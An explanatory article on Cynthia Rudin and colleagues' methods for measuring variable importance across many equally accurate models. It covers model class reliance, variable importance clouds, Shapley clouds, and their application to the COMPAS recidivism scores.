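# Cynthia Rudin's work on variable importance across many good models

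## Why one model's feature importances can mislead (2001–2017)

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, works on predictive models that people can read and check. Since 2018, she and her co-authors have built methods for measuring how much a variable matters when many different models fit the same data. In an April 2026 keynote summarized by INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research and analytics, she argued that many real problems have a large number of equally accurate models, so an analyst can choose a simple one without giving up accuracy.

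### Models, loss and shuffled variables

In this literature, a model is a rule that turns the known facts about a case into a prediction. For example, a hospital might use a patient's age and blood test results (the variables, or features) to predict whether the patient will survive. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts. The usual loss for a numerical outcome is the average squared error; for a yes-or-no outcome, it can be the share of cases the model gets wrong. Analysts limit their search to a model class, such as all linear models (weighted sums of the variables) or all small decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions), and normally keep the model in that class with the lowest loss.

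They then want to know which variables the chosen model depends on, perhaps to decide which blood test needs the most careful measurement. Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, published an influential way to find out in his 2001 paper *Random Forests*. His random forests are large collections of decision trees that vote on each prediction, each tree grown from a different random sample of the data. For each tree, Breiman took the cases left out of its training sample, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and ran them down the tree again. Shuffling keeps the same values but breaks their connection with the outcome. The resulting rise in the forest's error is the variable's permutation importance. One of his data sets held the votes of 435 members of Congress on 16 issues, from which the forest predicted each member's party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and a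 forest that used only that vote was wrong 4.3 percent of the time, about as often as one that used all 16.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any single fixed model and named it model reliance. They divide the expected loss after shuffling by the expected loss before. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles its loss. Other authors subtract the two losses, so 0 means no reliance. To estimate the ratio from a sample of n cases, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici give each case the variable's value from every other case in turn and average the loss over all n(n − 1) pairings, instead of shuffling at random.

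### Two identical predictors

A small example shows where this can go wrong. Suppose a data set has two variables, X1 and X2, that are exact copies, like one thermometer reading entered in two columns. Each has mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome Y equals X1 plus independent random noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. Under squared error, no model can get its loss below 1, because nothing in the data predicts the noise. Several linear models reach that minimum, including one that uses X1 as its prediction of Y, one that uses X2, and one that uses their average.

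Before any shuffling, the model that averages X1 and X2 predicts X1, since the copies agree, so its error is the noise and its loss is 1. Shuffling the X1 column replaces each value with a value X1′ from another case and leaves X2 unchanged. The model then predicts X1′/2 + X2/2. Since Y is X2 plus noise, the error becomes X2/2 − X1′/2 + noise. These three parts are independent, so their variances add up to a loss of 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5. On the ratio scale, the model's reliance on X1 is therefore 1.5/1 = 1.5.

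| Model | Loss | Loss with X1 shuffled | Reliance on X1 (ratio) | Reliance on X1 (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of X1 and X2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

More generally, a model that puts weight w on X1 and 1 − w on X2 has loss 1 and a reliance on X1 of 1 + 2w². An analyst who trained the model with w = 1 would report that X1 is crucial, while a colleague who trained the one with w = 0 would report that it is useless, and both would have measured correctly. The two models make identical predictions for every real case, because X1 and X2 are always equal there, and differ only on the shuffled data, where the two columns can disagree.

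Breiman observed that when two variables are identical, a random forest picks each about equally often. Shuffling either one therefore raises the error by the same amount, even though adding the second to a model that has the first gains nothing. Real variables that only partly overlap behave similarly. In his diabetes data, the forest's error was 23.1 percent with all variables and 29.7 percent with variable 2 alone. Variable 8 ranked second in importance, but adding it to variable 2 lowered the error only to 29.4 percent.

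### The Rashomon effect

A class of models often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression, and generally many of the resulting equations come within 1 percent of the lowest error. In the three possible equations Breiman wrote out, only variable 8 appears more than once, with a coefficient of −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third. His experiments showed the same effect in other kinds of model. Removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error, and 100 training runs of a small neural network produced 32 distinct solutions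 with about equal accuracy.

Breiman's best example from real data uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables each. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had earlier used the bootstrap to test the stability of a published selection of four important variables, repeating the analysis on 500 data sets drawn with replacement from the original. None of the four variables was chosen more than 60 percent of the time, and they concluded that the original selection deserved little trust. Breiman's forest singled out variables 12 and 17, and its error was 14.3 percent with either one alone and no lower with both. He instead attributed the instability to the fact that either variable could replace the other, so a model that included one left out the other, and neither was chosen very often. Diaconis and Efron had listed their selections for ten of the bootstrapped data sets, and seven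 included one or the other of the pair.

Breiman's "one possible fix" was to combine many competing models into one. He cited a study of toxic chemicals in which such an ensemble was more stable than a single model and predicted better. Fisher and colleagues reply that ensembles may have the same problem, because many different ones can also fit the data well. In the duplicate example, the average of X1 and X2 is an ensemble of the two simpler models, but so is a mixture with three quarters of the weight on X1. Both have a loss of 1, but reliance on X1 is 1.5 for the average and 2.125 for the mixture. A random forest would give a nearly even split, because it chooses between the copies at random. This usefully makes its answer more repeatable, but the even split comes from the forest's design, and the data don't favor it over other splits.

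Breiman's essay also contains a different answer, which is to trust the more accurate model. On the hepatitis data, logistic regression (the standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes) pointed to variables 7 and 11. Even when Breiman measured importance in it by shuffling, 12 and 17 were not among the top three. But logistic regression was wrong 17.4 percent of the time and the forest 12.3 percent, while predicting that every patient survives gives an error of 20.6 percent. He concluded that better predictions go with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. This is sound advice against reading importances off a poor model, but it helps much less when the good models are tied. The gap between his two methods is about eight of the 155 patients.

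Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that near-ties in accuracy between models are normal wherever the outcome is partly random, as in medicine, lending and criminal justice. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from very messy records, and no complex method improved on logistic regression. She also cites Bruce Hoadley, a designer of credit scores who commented on Breiman's essay when it appeared. Hoadley had found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on test data. When models perform this similarly, accuracy can't be used to decide which model's feature importances to believe.

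### Measuring importance without a fixed model

Two of the alternatives to shuffling avoid depending on one fixed model. In the first, an analyst trains a model on all the variables, removes one, trains again, and compares the losses. Fisher and colleagues call the result algorithm reliance, because the two models share only the training algorithm. It is the right measure for a clinic deciding whether to stop paying for a blood test. In the duplicate example, algorithm reliance for X1 is 1 on the ratio scale, because a model trained without X1 uses X2 and still has a loss of 1. It is also 1 for X2. Both copies therefore appear unimportant, although removing both doubles the loss to 2, the variance of Y. Algorithm reliance also does not measure how much either trained model depends on a variable. If a clinic already uses the model "predict X1", scrambling X1 would triple the model's loss,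 even though a model retrained without X1 would perform as well as the original.

The second alternative drops trained models from the definition altogether. Williamson and co-authors, in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020), treat importance as a summary of the true but unknown mechanism that generates the data. Let V be some measure of how well a function predicts in the whole population, with higher values better. Let f₀ be the best possible predictor that uses all the variables, and f₀,₋S the best possible one that has to do without the set S. The population-level importance of S is then

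V(f₀) − V(f₀,₋S),

or in the words of *Nonparametric Assessment of Variable Selection and Ranking Algorithms* (2023), the "amount of oracle predictiveness lost" when S is missing. The definition does not mention an algorithm, though anyone who wants to estimate the two terms from data still has to choose one. It remains in use: *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) takes the framework over for yes-or-no outcomes.

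If V is the share of variance explained, the best predictor in the duplicate example scores 0.5. It still scores 0.5 without X1, but 0 without both copies, so each copy has an importance of 0 and the pair has an importance of 0.5. These values are coherent and do not depend on which model an analyst trained. But they describe the population, not how a particular scoring tool in a hospital or court makes its predictions. Fisher and colleagues likewise distinguish research on inference, where they place an early version of Williamson's work from 2017, from their main interest, which is how prediction models achieve their accuracy. They therefore prefer the word "reliance" to "importance."

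### ProPublica and the COMPAS scores

Rudin and her co-authors return most often to the dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, did not publish the formula. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which it had obtained through a public records request. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression fitted to data on 6,172 defendants. The model used race, age, gender, number of prior offenses, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years to predict whether COMPAS would give a medium or high score rather than a low one. With the other inputs held fixed, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.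 For a man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no priors and no later offense, the published coefficients imply a chance of about 26 percent if he is Black and 18 percent if he is white. In a similar model of the scores for violent reoffending, the difference was 77 percent.

According to Dong and Rudin (2019) in *Variable Importance Clouds*, ProPublica found a model of the COMPAS scores that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS itself must depend on race, or on proxies for race beyond age and criminal history. They object that another model might fit the scores just as well without using race. They also imagine a case in which only past offending, whether or not the police noticed it, makes a person more likely to reoffend, and courts are readier to convict people who are young or Black. Age, race and criminal record would then each carry some information about past offending.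 One good model of reoffending might rely mainly on race, another on age and a third on criminal record, so finding the first would not show that reoffending depends on race.

This is correct as a point about inference, but it fits ProPublica's text only loosely. The methodology page presents the regression as a test of "racial disparities in the score controlling for other factors", not as proof that race is an input. COMPAS is known not to use race explicitly, as Fisher and colleagues note, so the open question is whether it uses proxies for race. A disparity between similar defendants can exist whatever the formula contains. Still, the problem also affects the 45 percent figure. ProPublica's model sorted age into three bands and gave every additional prior offense the same weight. A model that handled age and criminal record more finely might fit equally well and change the estimated effect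 of race in either direction.

The investigation's best-known finding comes from counting COMPAS's mistakes, so a second good model of the scores would not change it. ProPublica also followed 7,214 defendants for two years to see who reoffended. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 percent) as medium or high risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent). Among those who did, it had rated 48 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants as low risk. People disagree about whether unequal error rates amount to bias.

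Dong and Rudin ask "what if" a model that ignores race fit the COMPAS scores as well as one that uses it. Such a model would change what anyone could infer about how COMPAS works. Finding out whether a given class of models contains one requires searching the class using data, as Fisher and colleagues did when they reanalyzed the Broward County scores.

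## Model class reliance: the range of importance among good models (2018–2019)

Fisher and colleagues found a way to search a class of models to determine how little and how much a good model can rely on a variable. They submitted the work in November 2018 and published it a year later.

### Which models count as good

They start from a reference model, f_ref, whose accuracy sets the standard. A hospital might use the flowchart with which its emergency room already predicts how severe an injury is. The analyst then picks a tolerance, ε, which is the extra loss a model may have and still count as good. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class F that meets this standard:

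R(ε) = {f in F : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of f_ref + ε}.

The theory requires the analyst to fix the reference model in advance, for example by training it on a separate part of the data. The best model in the class would be the natural reference, but nobody knows which one it is. Any other model in the class has at least as high a loss, so using it as the reference can add models to the set but can't exclude any that belong there.

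Each model f in the set has its own model reliance,

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f),

where e_orig and e_switch are its expected losses before and after shuffling X1. Model class reliance (MCR) is the range of these values over the set:

MCR−(ε) = the minimum of MR(f) over R(ε), and MCR+(ε) = the maximum.

If the maximum is low, no good model depends much on the variable, and analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy, whatever model they choose later. If the minimum is high, every good model depends heavily on the variable. A wide range means that some good models use the variable and others can do without it. The range depends on the model class and the tolerance, and enlarging either can only widen it. It does not depend on the training algorithm, and the class can mix different kinds of model, such as linear models and small decision trees.

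In the example with two duplicate predictors, a model with weight w on X1 and 1 − w on X2 has a reliance on X1 of 1 + 2w² on the ratio scale. With a tolerance of zero and coefficients between 0 and 1, MCR therefore runs from 1 to 3 for each predictor. If X2 were unrelated to X1 and Y, only the model "predict X1" would reach the minimum loss, and the range for X1 would shrink to the single value 3.

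Without a limit on the coefficients, the range for the duplicates has no upper bound. The models 2X1 − X2 and 10X1 − 9X2 both predict X1 for every real case, but their reliance on X1 is 9 and 201, respectively.

The definition also lets an analyst shuffle several variables together. If both copies take their values from the same other case, every one of these models has a reliance of 3, however it divides the weight between the copies. The range for the pair is 3 to 3, so a model can do without either copy but not without both.

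### Estimating the range from a sample

With real data, analysts have to estimate expected losses using average losses in a sample, which creates two sources of error. A model may look good or bad by chance, and its measured reliance may differ from its true reliance.

Fisher and colleagues prove two kinds of bound to deal with this. For the "outer" bound, they raise the tolerance enough that the sample's Rashomon set almost certainly includes the true extreme model, then add a margin for the error in measuring that model's reliance. The resulting interval very probably contains the true range. For the "inner" bound, they lower the tolerance until only truly good models are likely to enter the set, then subtract a margin. The inner bound requires a limit on how complex the model class is, because in a very flexible class some model will always fit the sample by chance.

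Both bounds converge to the true range as the sample grows, which justifies using the sample's range as an estimate. But the authors call the resulting intervals "impractically large". For example, suppose that the loss is the share of cases a model gets wrong, the best models are wrong about 30 percent of the time, and the sample has 1,000 cases. For 95 percent confidence in the upper end, the outer bound raises the tolerance by about 0.09, so it admits models that are wrong 39 percent of the time. If the analyst sets the formula's minimum loss at 0.15, half the best models' error, as the authors suggest, the margin then adds about 2 to the reliance. On the ratio scale, that equals the distance between no reliance (1) and a tripled loss (3).

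They therefore use the bootstrap in practice. They compute the range in each of 500 resampled data sets and take the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends. (Rudin's later work on resampling returned to how much such ranges vary.)

### Searching a class that is too large to list

A class of linear models is infinite, so no one can compute each model's reliance and pick the extremes. Minimizing the ratio e_switch/e_orig directly is also awkward, so Fisher and colleagues instead solve a series of easier problems, each of which minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses.

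For the lower end of the range, let c be the highest loss a good model may have. For any number γ, let m be the smallest value of e_switch + γe_orig among models in the class. Every model then satisfies e_switch + γe_orig ≥ m, and dividing by e_orig gives MR ≥ m/e_orig − γ. If m is not negative, no good model can have a reliance below m/c − γ. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval of possible values, finds the γ that makes this bound tightest. In the duplicate example with c = 1 and γ = 1, the model "predict X2" gives the smallest sum, 2, so the bound is 2/1 − 1 = 1, which equals the true minimum.

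When γ is positive, each step amounts to ordinary training on a larger, reweighted data set that contains both the real cases and the shuffled ones. The upper end of the range is harder to compute because it requires a negative weight on the shuffled loss, which means looking for a model that predicts well on real cases and badly on shuffled ones. This problem may have many local minima even when ordinary training has only one.

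Linear models avoid the difficulty. For a model that predicts β₁X1 + β₂X2, with squared error, the authors show that

MR = 1 + (2/e_orig) × [β₁Cov(Y, X1) − β₁β₂Cov(X1, X2)].

The first covariance measures how closely X1 moves with the outcome, and the second measures how closely the two predictors move together. Both are 1 for the duplicates, so a model with weights w and 1 − w has a reliance of 1 + 2[w − w(1 − w)] = 1 + 2w², as before. Computing the reliance of one linear model takes time proportional to the number of cases n, even though the definition averages over n(n − 1) pairings.

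Fisher and colleagues could compute the range for linear models, with or without a limit on the size of the coefficients. With more effort, they could also compute it for kernel regression, which predicts from a case's similarity to a list of reference cases. For many other classes, they could compute only the lower end of the range or give cautious bounds that might be slow to compute. They left computing the range for neural networks as an open problem, since even finding the neural network with the lowest loss is unsolved.

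### Forests and sparse models

*Model Class Reliance for Random Forests* (Smith, Mansilla and Goulding, 2020) extended the range to Breiman's forests. It measures reliance as a difference in losses, so 0 means no reliance. To find the upper end for X1, the algorithm replaces other variables in each tree with X1 wherever X1 would divide the cases in the same way. It then exchanges each tree for whichever tree in the forest makes identical predictions on all the data and relies most on X1. To find the lower end, it replaces X1 with other variables under the same condition, then chooses the matching trees that rely least on X1. With the duplicates, a forest that uses both copies equally would become one that uses only X1 at the upper end and one that never uses X1 at the lower end.

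The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of cases, but the result is an estimate. The search covers only forests whose trees predict exactly as the originals do, so it can miss a good model that predicts a little differently, and the range may come out too narrow. On synthetic data with a known answer, Smith and colleagues recovered the maximum almost exactly. Three of the four referees for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS recommended acceptance. The fourth objected that the submission did not compare the method with simpler ones based on retraining, and NeurIPS's published meta-review of *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests* (2020) agreed.

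Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, cover sparse generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regressions restricted to a small number of variables. They search through possible sets of variables and discard a branch of the search only when they can prove that no set in it comes within a chosen percentage of the best model found so far. A standard search would discard every branch that cannot beat that model. Keeping the near-best branches produces a complete list of the good sets, each with its best-fitting coefficients. To measure reliance, Liu and Lodi delete a variable's contribution to the prediction instead of shuffling its values, and report the smallest and largest increase in loss.

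Liu and Lodi tried this on synthetic data with 1,000 cases and 1,000 variables, in which neighboring variables had a correlation of 0.9. The best model used variable 599, although the outcome depended on variable 600. The two had similar importance across the 1,000 best models, so the list showed that one could substitute for the other, which could not be seen from the best model alone. The reported range could still be too narrow, because they capped the list at 1,000 models and kept only one set of coefficients for each set of variables.

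Researchers can now also list or approximate the good models among small decision trees, simple risk scores and additive models, according to *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025). The same review includes one kind of neural network, which classifies images by comparing their parts with learned examples. For neural networks in general, *VAR* (2025) mentions only incomplete samples of good models. Such a sample can prove only a minimum width for the range of importance.

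### What the range shows about COMPAS

Fisher and colleagues applied MCR to the Broward County records that ProPublica published. They kept the 3,373 defendants listed as African-American or Caucasian, because the other groups were too small, and predicted the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. They used 500 defendants to define a class of kernel regressions and train the reference model, and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. The tolerance was 10 percent of the loss estimated on those 500 defendants.

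They sorted the variables into an "admissible" group (age, number of prior offenses and whether the current charge was a felony) and an "inadmissible" group (race and sex), then shuffled each group as a unit. The results below are ratios, so 1 means no reliance.

| Measure | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Algorithm reliance (retraining without the group) | 0.94 | 1.87 |
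| Model class reliance | 1.00–1.56 | 1.77–3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 1.00–1.73 | 1.62–3.96 |

The lower end of 1.00 for race and sex means that some good model does not rely on them at all. This answers the "what if" question that Dong and Rudin raised, at least for the violence score and this tolerance. Another good model relies on race and sex enough that shuffling them raises its loss by 56 percent, which neither the reference model nor retraining would have revealed. Every good model relies more on age, priors and the charge than any good model relies on race and sex, although the bootstrap intervals overlap slightly, between 1.62 and 1.73.

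The authors conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest role in the COMPAS score. The table describes their kernel models, and COMPAS is not one of them, so they assume that the class contains at least one good model that relies on race and sex exactly as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. They make a matching assumption about the admissible variables. These assumptions are weaker than the usual one, that an analyst has chosen the right type of model, because COMPAS need not belong to the class. But no one can check them without access to the COMPAS formula. The authors also note that, because of the limits they placed on the class, no model in it, good or bad, can have a reliance on the admissible variables above 3.61. If COMPAS relies on those variables more than that, the range is too low.

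Proxies inside the data are a bigger problem. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behavior, a count of prior offenses reflects race as well as conduct. The study treats all reliance on that count as admissible, so a version of COMPAS that used priors largely as a stand-in for race could produce the same table. The result does limit how much race and sex add to predictions of the score once age, priors and the charge are known. It is compatible with ProPublica's finding that similar defendants of different races received different scores, since modest reliance on race could produce such a gap.

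### When no model in the class is right

The authors tested the same kind of assumption in a simulation with a known mechanism. The outcome was X1 + 2X2 − γ(X1² + X2²) plus noise, where γ sets how curved the relationship is (it is unrelated to the γ in the search). The analyst used only linear models, which are wrong whenever γ is above 0. The authors wanted a 95 percent interval for how much the true function relies on each variable. They compared the bootstrap interval for MCR with a standard one, made by retraining a single linear model on each resampled data set.

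The MCR intervals reached the intended coverage up to γ = 0.3, where the standard intervals began to fail. From 0.4 upward, both missed the true value too often. Doubling the sample from 400 to 800 cases generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. At least 95.9 percent of the bootstrap intervals contained the true MCR of the linear class, so the bootstrap did not cause the failures. They occurred mostly because no good linear model relied on the variables as the true function did.

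MCR thus gave partial protection, and its intervals were about two to four times as wide as the standard ones. The kernel models in the COMPAS study can fit curved relationships, so this failure is less likely there. But in the simulation the analyst had every variable that mattered, while COMPAS may use information that is missing from the Broward County data.

### Shuffling creates impossible cases

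A different objection to model reliance itself is that shuffling one column can produce people who could not exist, such as retired children. Training data contain no such cases, so a model's predictions for them may be arbitrary. Hooker and co-authors raised this objection in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). They also proved that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling raises the average squared error by twice the squared coefficient times the variable's variance. For the duplicates, this increase is 2w², the same result as above on the difference scale. The entire increase comes from impossible cases in which the two copies disagree. The reliance of 201 for 10X1 − 9X2 correctly describes what would happen if one column failed, but no evidence about Y supports it.

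This problem affects the COMPAS study less than the duplicate example. The authors shuffled whole groups of variables, so each defendant's age, priors and charge stayed together. Almost any combination of these with a race and a sex could occur.

Fisher and colleagues offer conditional model reliance for cases where the problem is serious. It swaps values of X1 only between cases that match on all the other variables, then divides the resulting loss by the original loss. It therefore measures reliance on the information that only X1 supplies. In their example, an analyst predicting promotions may want to know what wealth adds beyond age, since the two are correlated. When X1 and X2 are duplicates, cases that match on X2 also match on X1, so the swap changes nothing and conditional reliance is 1 for every model, even 10X1 − 9X2. This removes the infinite range, but it also gives a value of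 1 to the model "predict X1", whose loss would triple if the X1 column alone were corrupted.

Matches are hard to find in practice when there are several continuous variables, because hardly any two cases agree on all of them. The paper suggests predicting X1 from the other variables and exchanging only the residuals, the parts of X1 that this prediction misses. That works if the size and spread of the residuals do not depend on the other variables.

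Borgonovo, Cappelli, Rudin and colleagues (2026) later criticized both kinds of shuffling in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They call methods that shuffle freely "flawed due to extrapolation errors" and show that exchanging residuals does not fully solve the problem. In their example, two variables lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. Adding one case's residual to another case's predicted value sometimes gives a result outside that range. They instead convert each variable to a bell-curve scale according to its ranks, exchange the residuals on that scale, and convert back, which keeps every value within the range of the data. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the variables have a joint normal distribution on the converted scale. The proof does not apply to variables related in other ways, such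 as by a strict rule that forbids certain combinations.

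## Variable importance clouds: how the importance of one variable depends on another's (2019–2022)

A range describes one variable at a time. In the duplicate example, each copy has a range of 1 to 3 on the ratio scale. From those two ranges, an analyst could not rule out a good model that ignores both copies, although no such model exists. A model with weight w on X1 and 1 − w on X2 has a reliance of 1 + 2w² on X1 and 1 + 2(1 − w)² on X2. On a graph with one axis for each copy, the models with w between 0 and 1 form a curve that falls from (1, 3) through (1.5, 1.5) to (3, 1). The curve does not pass through (1, 1), the point for a model that ignores both copies.

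Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Exploring the cloud of variable importance*, the journal version of their 2019 paper, call such a set of points a variable importance cloud (VIC). They compare each model with the best one in the class, f*, and set the tolerance ε as a percentage, so a model f is good if its loss is at most (1 + ε) times that of f*. If R is the set of good models and MR₁(f), …, MR_d(f) are a model's reliances on the d variables, then

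VIC = {(MR₁(f), …, MR_d(f)) : f in R}.

The cloud's range along a variable's axis is that variable's model class reliance. A six-dimensional cloud cannot be drawn, so Dong and Rudin project it onto two variables at a time and call the resulting panels a variable importance diagram (VID).

A downward slope in a panel means that the two variables can replace each other, since good models that rely less on one rely more on the other. An upward slope means that good models tend to use the two together. The duplicates X1 and X2 produce an upward slope when weights can be below 0 or above 1. The model 2X1 − X2 lies at (9, 3) and 10X1 − 9X2 at (201, 163), because a large weight on one copy needs an opposite weight on the other to cancel it.

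Panels that each plot two variables can still fail to show substitution among three. If X3 were a third copy, every panel would contain the point (1, 1), because a model can leave out any two copies and use the remaining one.

### The shape of the cloud in linear models

On the difference scale, the formula for a linear model's reliance on X1 becomes

MR₁ = 2β₁[Cov(Y, X1) − β₂Cov(X1, X2)].

If the predictors are uncorrelated, the last term disappears and reliance is proportional to the coefficient. Squared error is a quadratic function of the coefficients, so the coefficients of the good models fill an ellipsoid around the best ones. Converting coefficients to reliances only rescales each axis, so the cloud is also an ellipsoid.

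Dong and Rudin's first figure has two uncorrelated predictors, X1 and X2, whose correlations with the outcome are 0.4 and 0.5. If every variable has variance 1, the best coefficients β₁ and β₂ equal these correlations, and the lowest loss is 1 − 0.4² − 0.5² = 0.59. A 5 percent tolerance allows an extra loss of 0.0295, so each coefficient can move at most √0.0295, or about 0.17, from its best value. Reliance on X1 is 0.8β₁ and reliance on X2 is β₂, so the cloud is an ellipse centered on (0.32, 0.50), with ranges of about 0.18 to 0.46 for X1 and 0.33 to 0.67 for X2. The ellipse is not tilted, but no good model reaches the top of both ranges, because reaching either one takes all the extra loss allowed.

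Correlation between the predictors tilts and bends the ellipse. If X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the best coefficients become 0.2 and 0.4, which puts the best model at (0.08, 0.32). Moving as much weight from X2 to X1 as the tolerance allows gives (0.23, 0.13), and moving as much as possible the other way gives (0.00, 0.58). The cloud now falls steeply at first and then more gently, like the duplicates' curve.

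### Finding good models to plot

Logistic regression has no such exact formula, but its loss is approximately quadratic near the best model, so the coefficients of the good models roughly fill an ellipsoid. Dong and Rudin approximate that ellipsoid, draw random sets of coefficients from it, and calculate how much each model relies on every variable. Each good model they draw adds one point to the cloud.

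Decision trees have no coefficients to vary, so Dong and Rudin find other good trees by flipping the predictions of some leaves, the groups into which a tree sorts cases. If all the variables are yes-or-no questions, the number of leaves is limited (at most 64 with six variables). Each leaf gets one prediction, and the most accurate choice is the majority outcome in that leaf. If 60 defendants in a leaf reoffended and 55 did not, flipping the prediction adds only five errors, while flipping it in a leaf split 60 to 10 adds 50. Most of the alternatives therefore come from leaves that are almost evenly split.

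### Reoffending in Broward County

Dong and Rudin applied both methods to 7,214 defendants from the ProPublica data. The models predicted whether a person would reoffend within two years from six yes-or-no variables: age, race, gender, prior record, juvenile record and current charge. *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the ranges for the logistic regressions, with a 5 percent tolerance. On the ratio scale, every variable has a lower end of about 0.99, so for each variable there is a good model that can do without it. A value below 1 means that shuffling the variable slightly improved the predictions. The upper ends are 1.12 for prior record, 1.10 for juvenile record, 1.06 for age, 1.04 for race, 1.03 for gender and 1.02 for the charge.

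The diagram also shows how these reliances are connected. Race matters more in models where prior record matters less, so the two partly replace each other, as in Dong and Rudin's hypothetical case. Juvenile record made up for the loss of prior record most efficiently.

These models predict reoffending, not the COMPAS score, so they do not test ProPublica's claim directly. Their variables were also coarse: age recorded only whether a defendant was over 20, which separated 220 people from the other 6,994, and prior record did not distinguish one earlier offense from ten. With finer variables, race might add less to the predictions.

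Like the range, the cloud depends on the model class. A logistic regression that adds up the six variables cannot represent an effect of prior record that exists only for young defendants, but a tree can. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes methods based on many good models as "hoping that some of these models reflect" the process that generated the data.

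### Choosing a model from the cloud

An analyst who distrusts a variable can look through the cloud for a good model that relies on it less. In the supplement to *Exploring the cloud of variable importance*, Dong and Rudin tried this on the coffee-shop cases from a survey in which 752 people said whether they would accept coupons in various situations (12,684 cases across the whole survey). Every good logistic regression relied on whether the person ever drinks coffee (1.19 to 1.31 on the ratio scale), and none relied on whether it was sunny. Dong and Rudin doubted the variable recording whether the person had no urgent place to go, because the survey did not put anyone in an urgent situation.

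The best model had a reliance of 1.10 on that variable and a loss of 2,296. The good model that relied on it least had a reliance of 1.06 and a loss of 2,366, about 3 percent higher. That model relied slightly more on drinking coffee, traveling toward the shop and being with friends. Choosing it over the best model isn't worthwhile unless the variable is very unreliable. If the variable's values were pure noise, the best model's loss would be about 2,526 and the other model's about 2,508, which is less than 1 percent lower.

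### Shapley values and intensive care

Many analysts measure importance with Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, instead of shuffling one variable at a time. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, built a cloud from them. Let w(S) be how much a model lowers the loss, compared with always predicting its average, when it knows only the variables in S. The Shapley importance of variable j is

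φ_j = (1/d) × the sum, over all sets S without j, of [w(S ∪ {j}) − w(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|),

where |S| is the number of variables in S and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. This is the average gain from adding j to what the model already knows.

The result depends on how the calculation fills in the unknown variables. In theory, it should fill them in based on the known ones. Each duplicate then gets an importance of 0.5 in every good model, because knowing one copy means knowing the other, and the cloud shrinks to a point. That usually takes too much computation, so the software fills in values as if the variables were largely independent. With full independence, a model with weight w on X1 gives X1 an importance of w and X2 an importance of 1 − w, and the cloud is a straight line sloping downward.

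Under this shortcut, 10X1 − 9X2 gives X1 an importance of 10 and X2 an importance of −9, although a negative value normally means that a variable contributes nothing useful. Ning and colleagues suspect that large negative values are artifacts of correlation, so they drop the minus sign for any variable when the other variables can predict more than half of its variance. They note that this threshold has not yet been shown to work on other data.

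Their main example uses data on 20,000 intensive-care patients, with 21 variables such as age, blood tests and vital signs. They trained a logistic regression on 17,000 patients to predict death, sampled 350 models whose loss was within 5 percent of that model's, and measured importance on the other 3,000 patients. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, ranked 14th in the best model and 13th on average across the 350. But it ranked in the top seven in 19 of them, so a hospital that wanted a model based more on creatinine could start from those. In those 19 models, hemoglobin and hematocrit fell in rank, while the other variables changed little.

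Ning and colleagues also combine the models' results into one average importance score for each variable, treating each model like a separate study in a meta-analysis. They call a variable significant if a 95 percent interval for its importance in the next sampled model lies above zero. The score summarizes the cloud's hundreds of points, but it depends on how often the sampling method draws each kind of model, which the data do not determine.

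Ning, Ong and colleagues reanalyzed the reoffending data this way in their 2021 preprint, *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*. Race ranked second of the six variables in the best logistic regression but was not significant across 350 good models, and they concluded that its importance in the best model "was likely a random noise." The coefficient they report for race contradicts this. It is 0.416 with a standard error of 0.053, nearly eight standard errors from zero. By a rough calculation from those numbers, leaving race out would raise the loss by less than 1 percent, well within the 5 percent tolerance. Race therefore does give some information about reoffending in these data, but so little that an accurate model can omit it. With thousands of cases, a 5 percent tolerance includes many models that a statistical test would reject.

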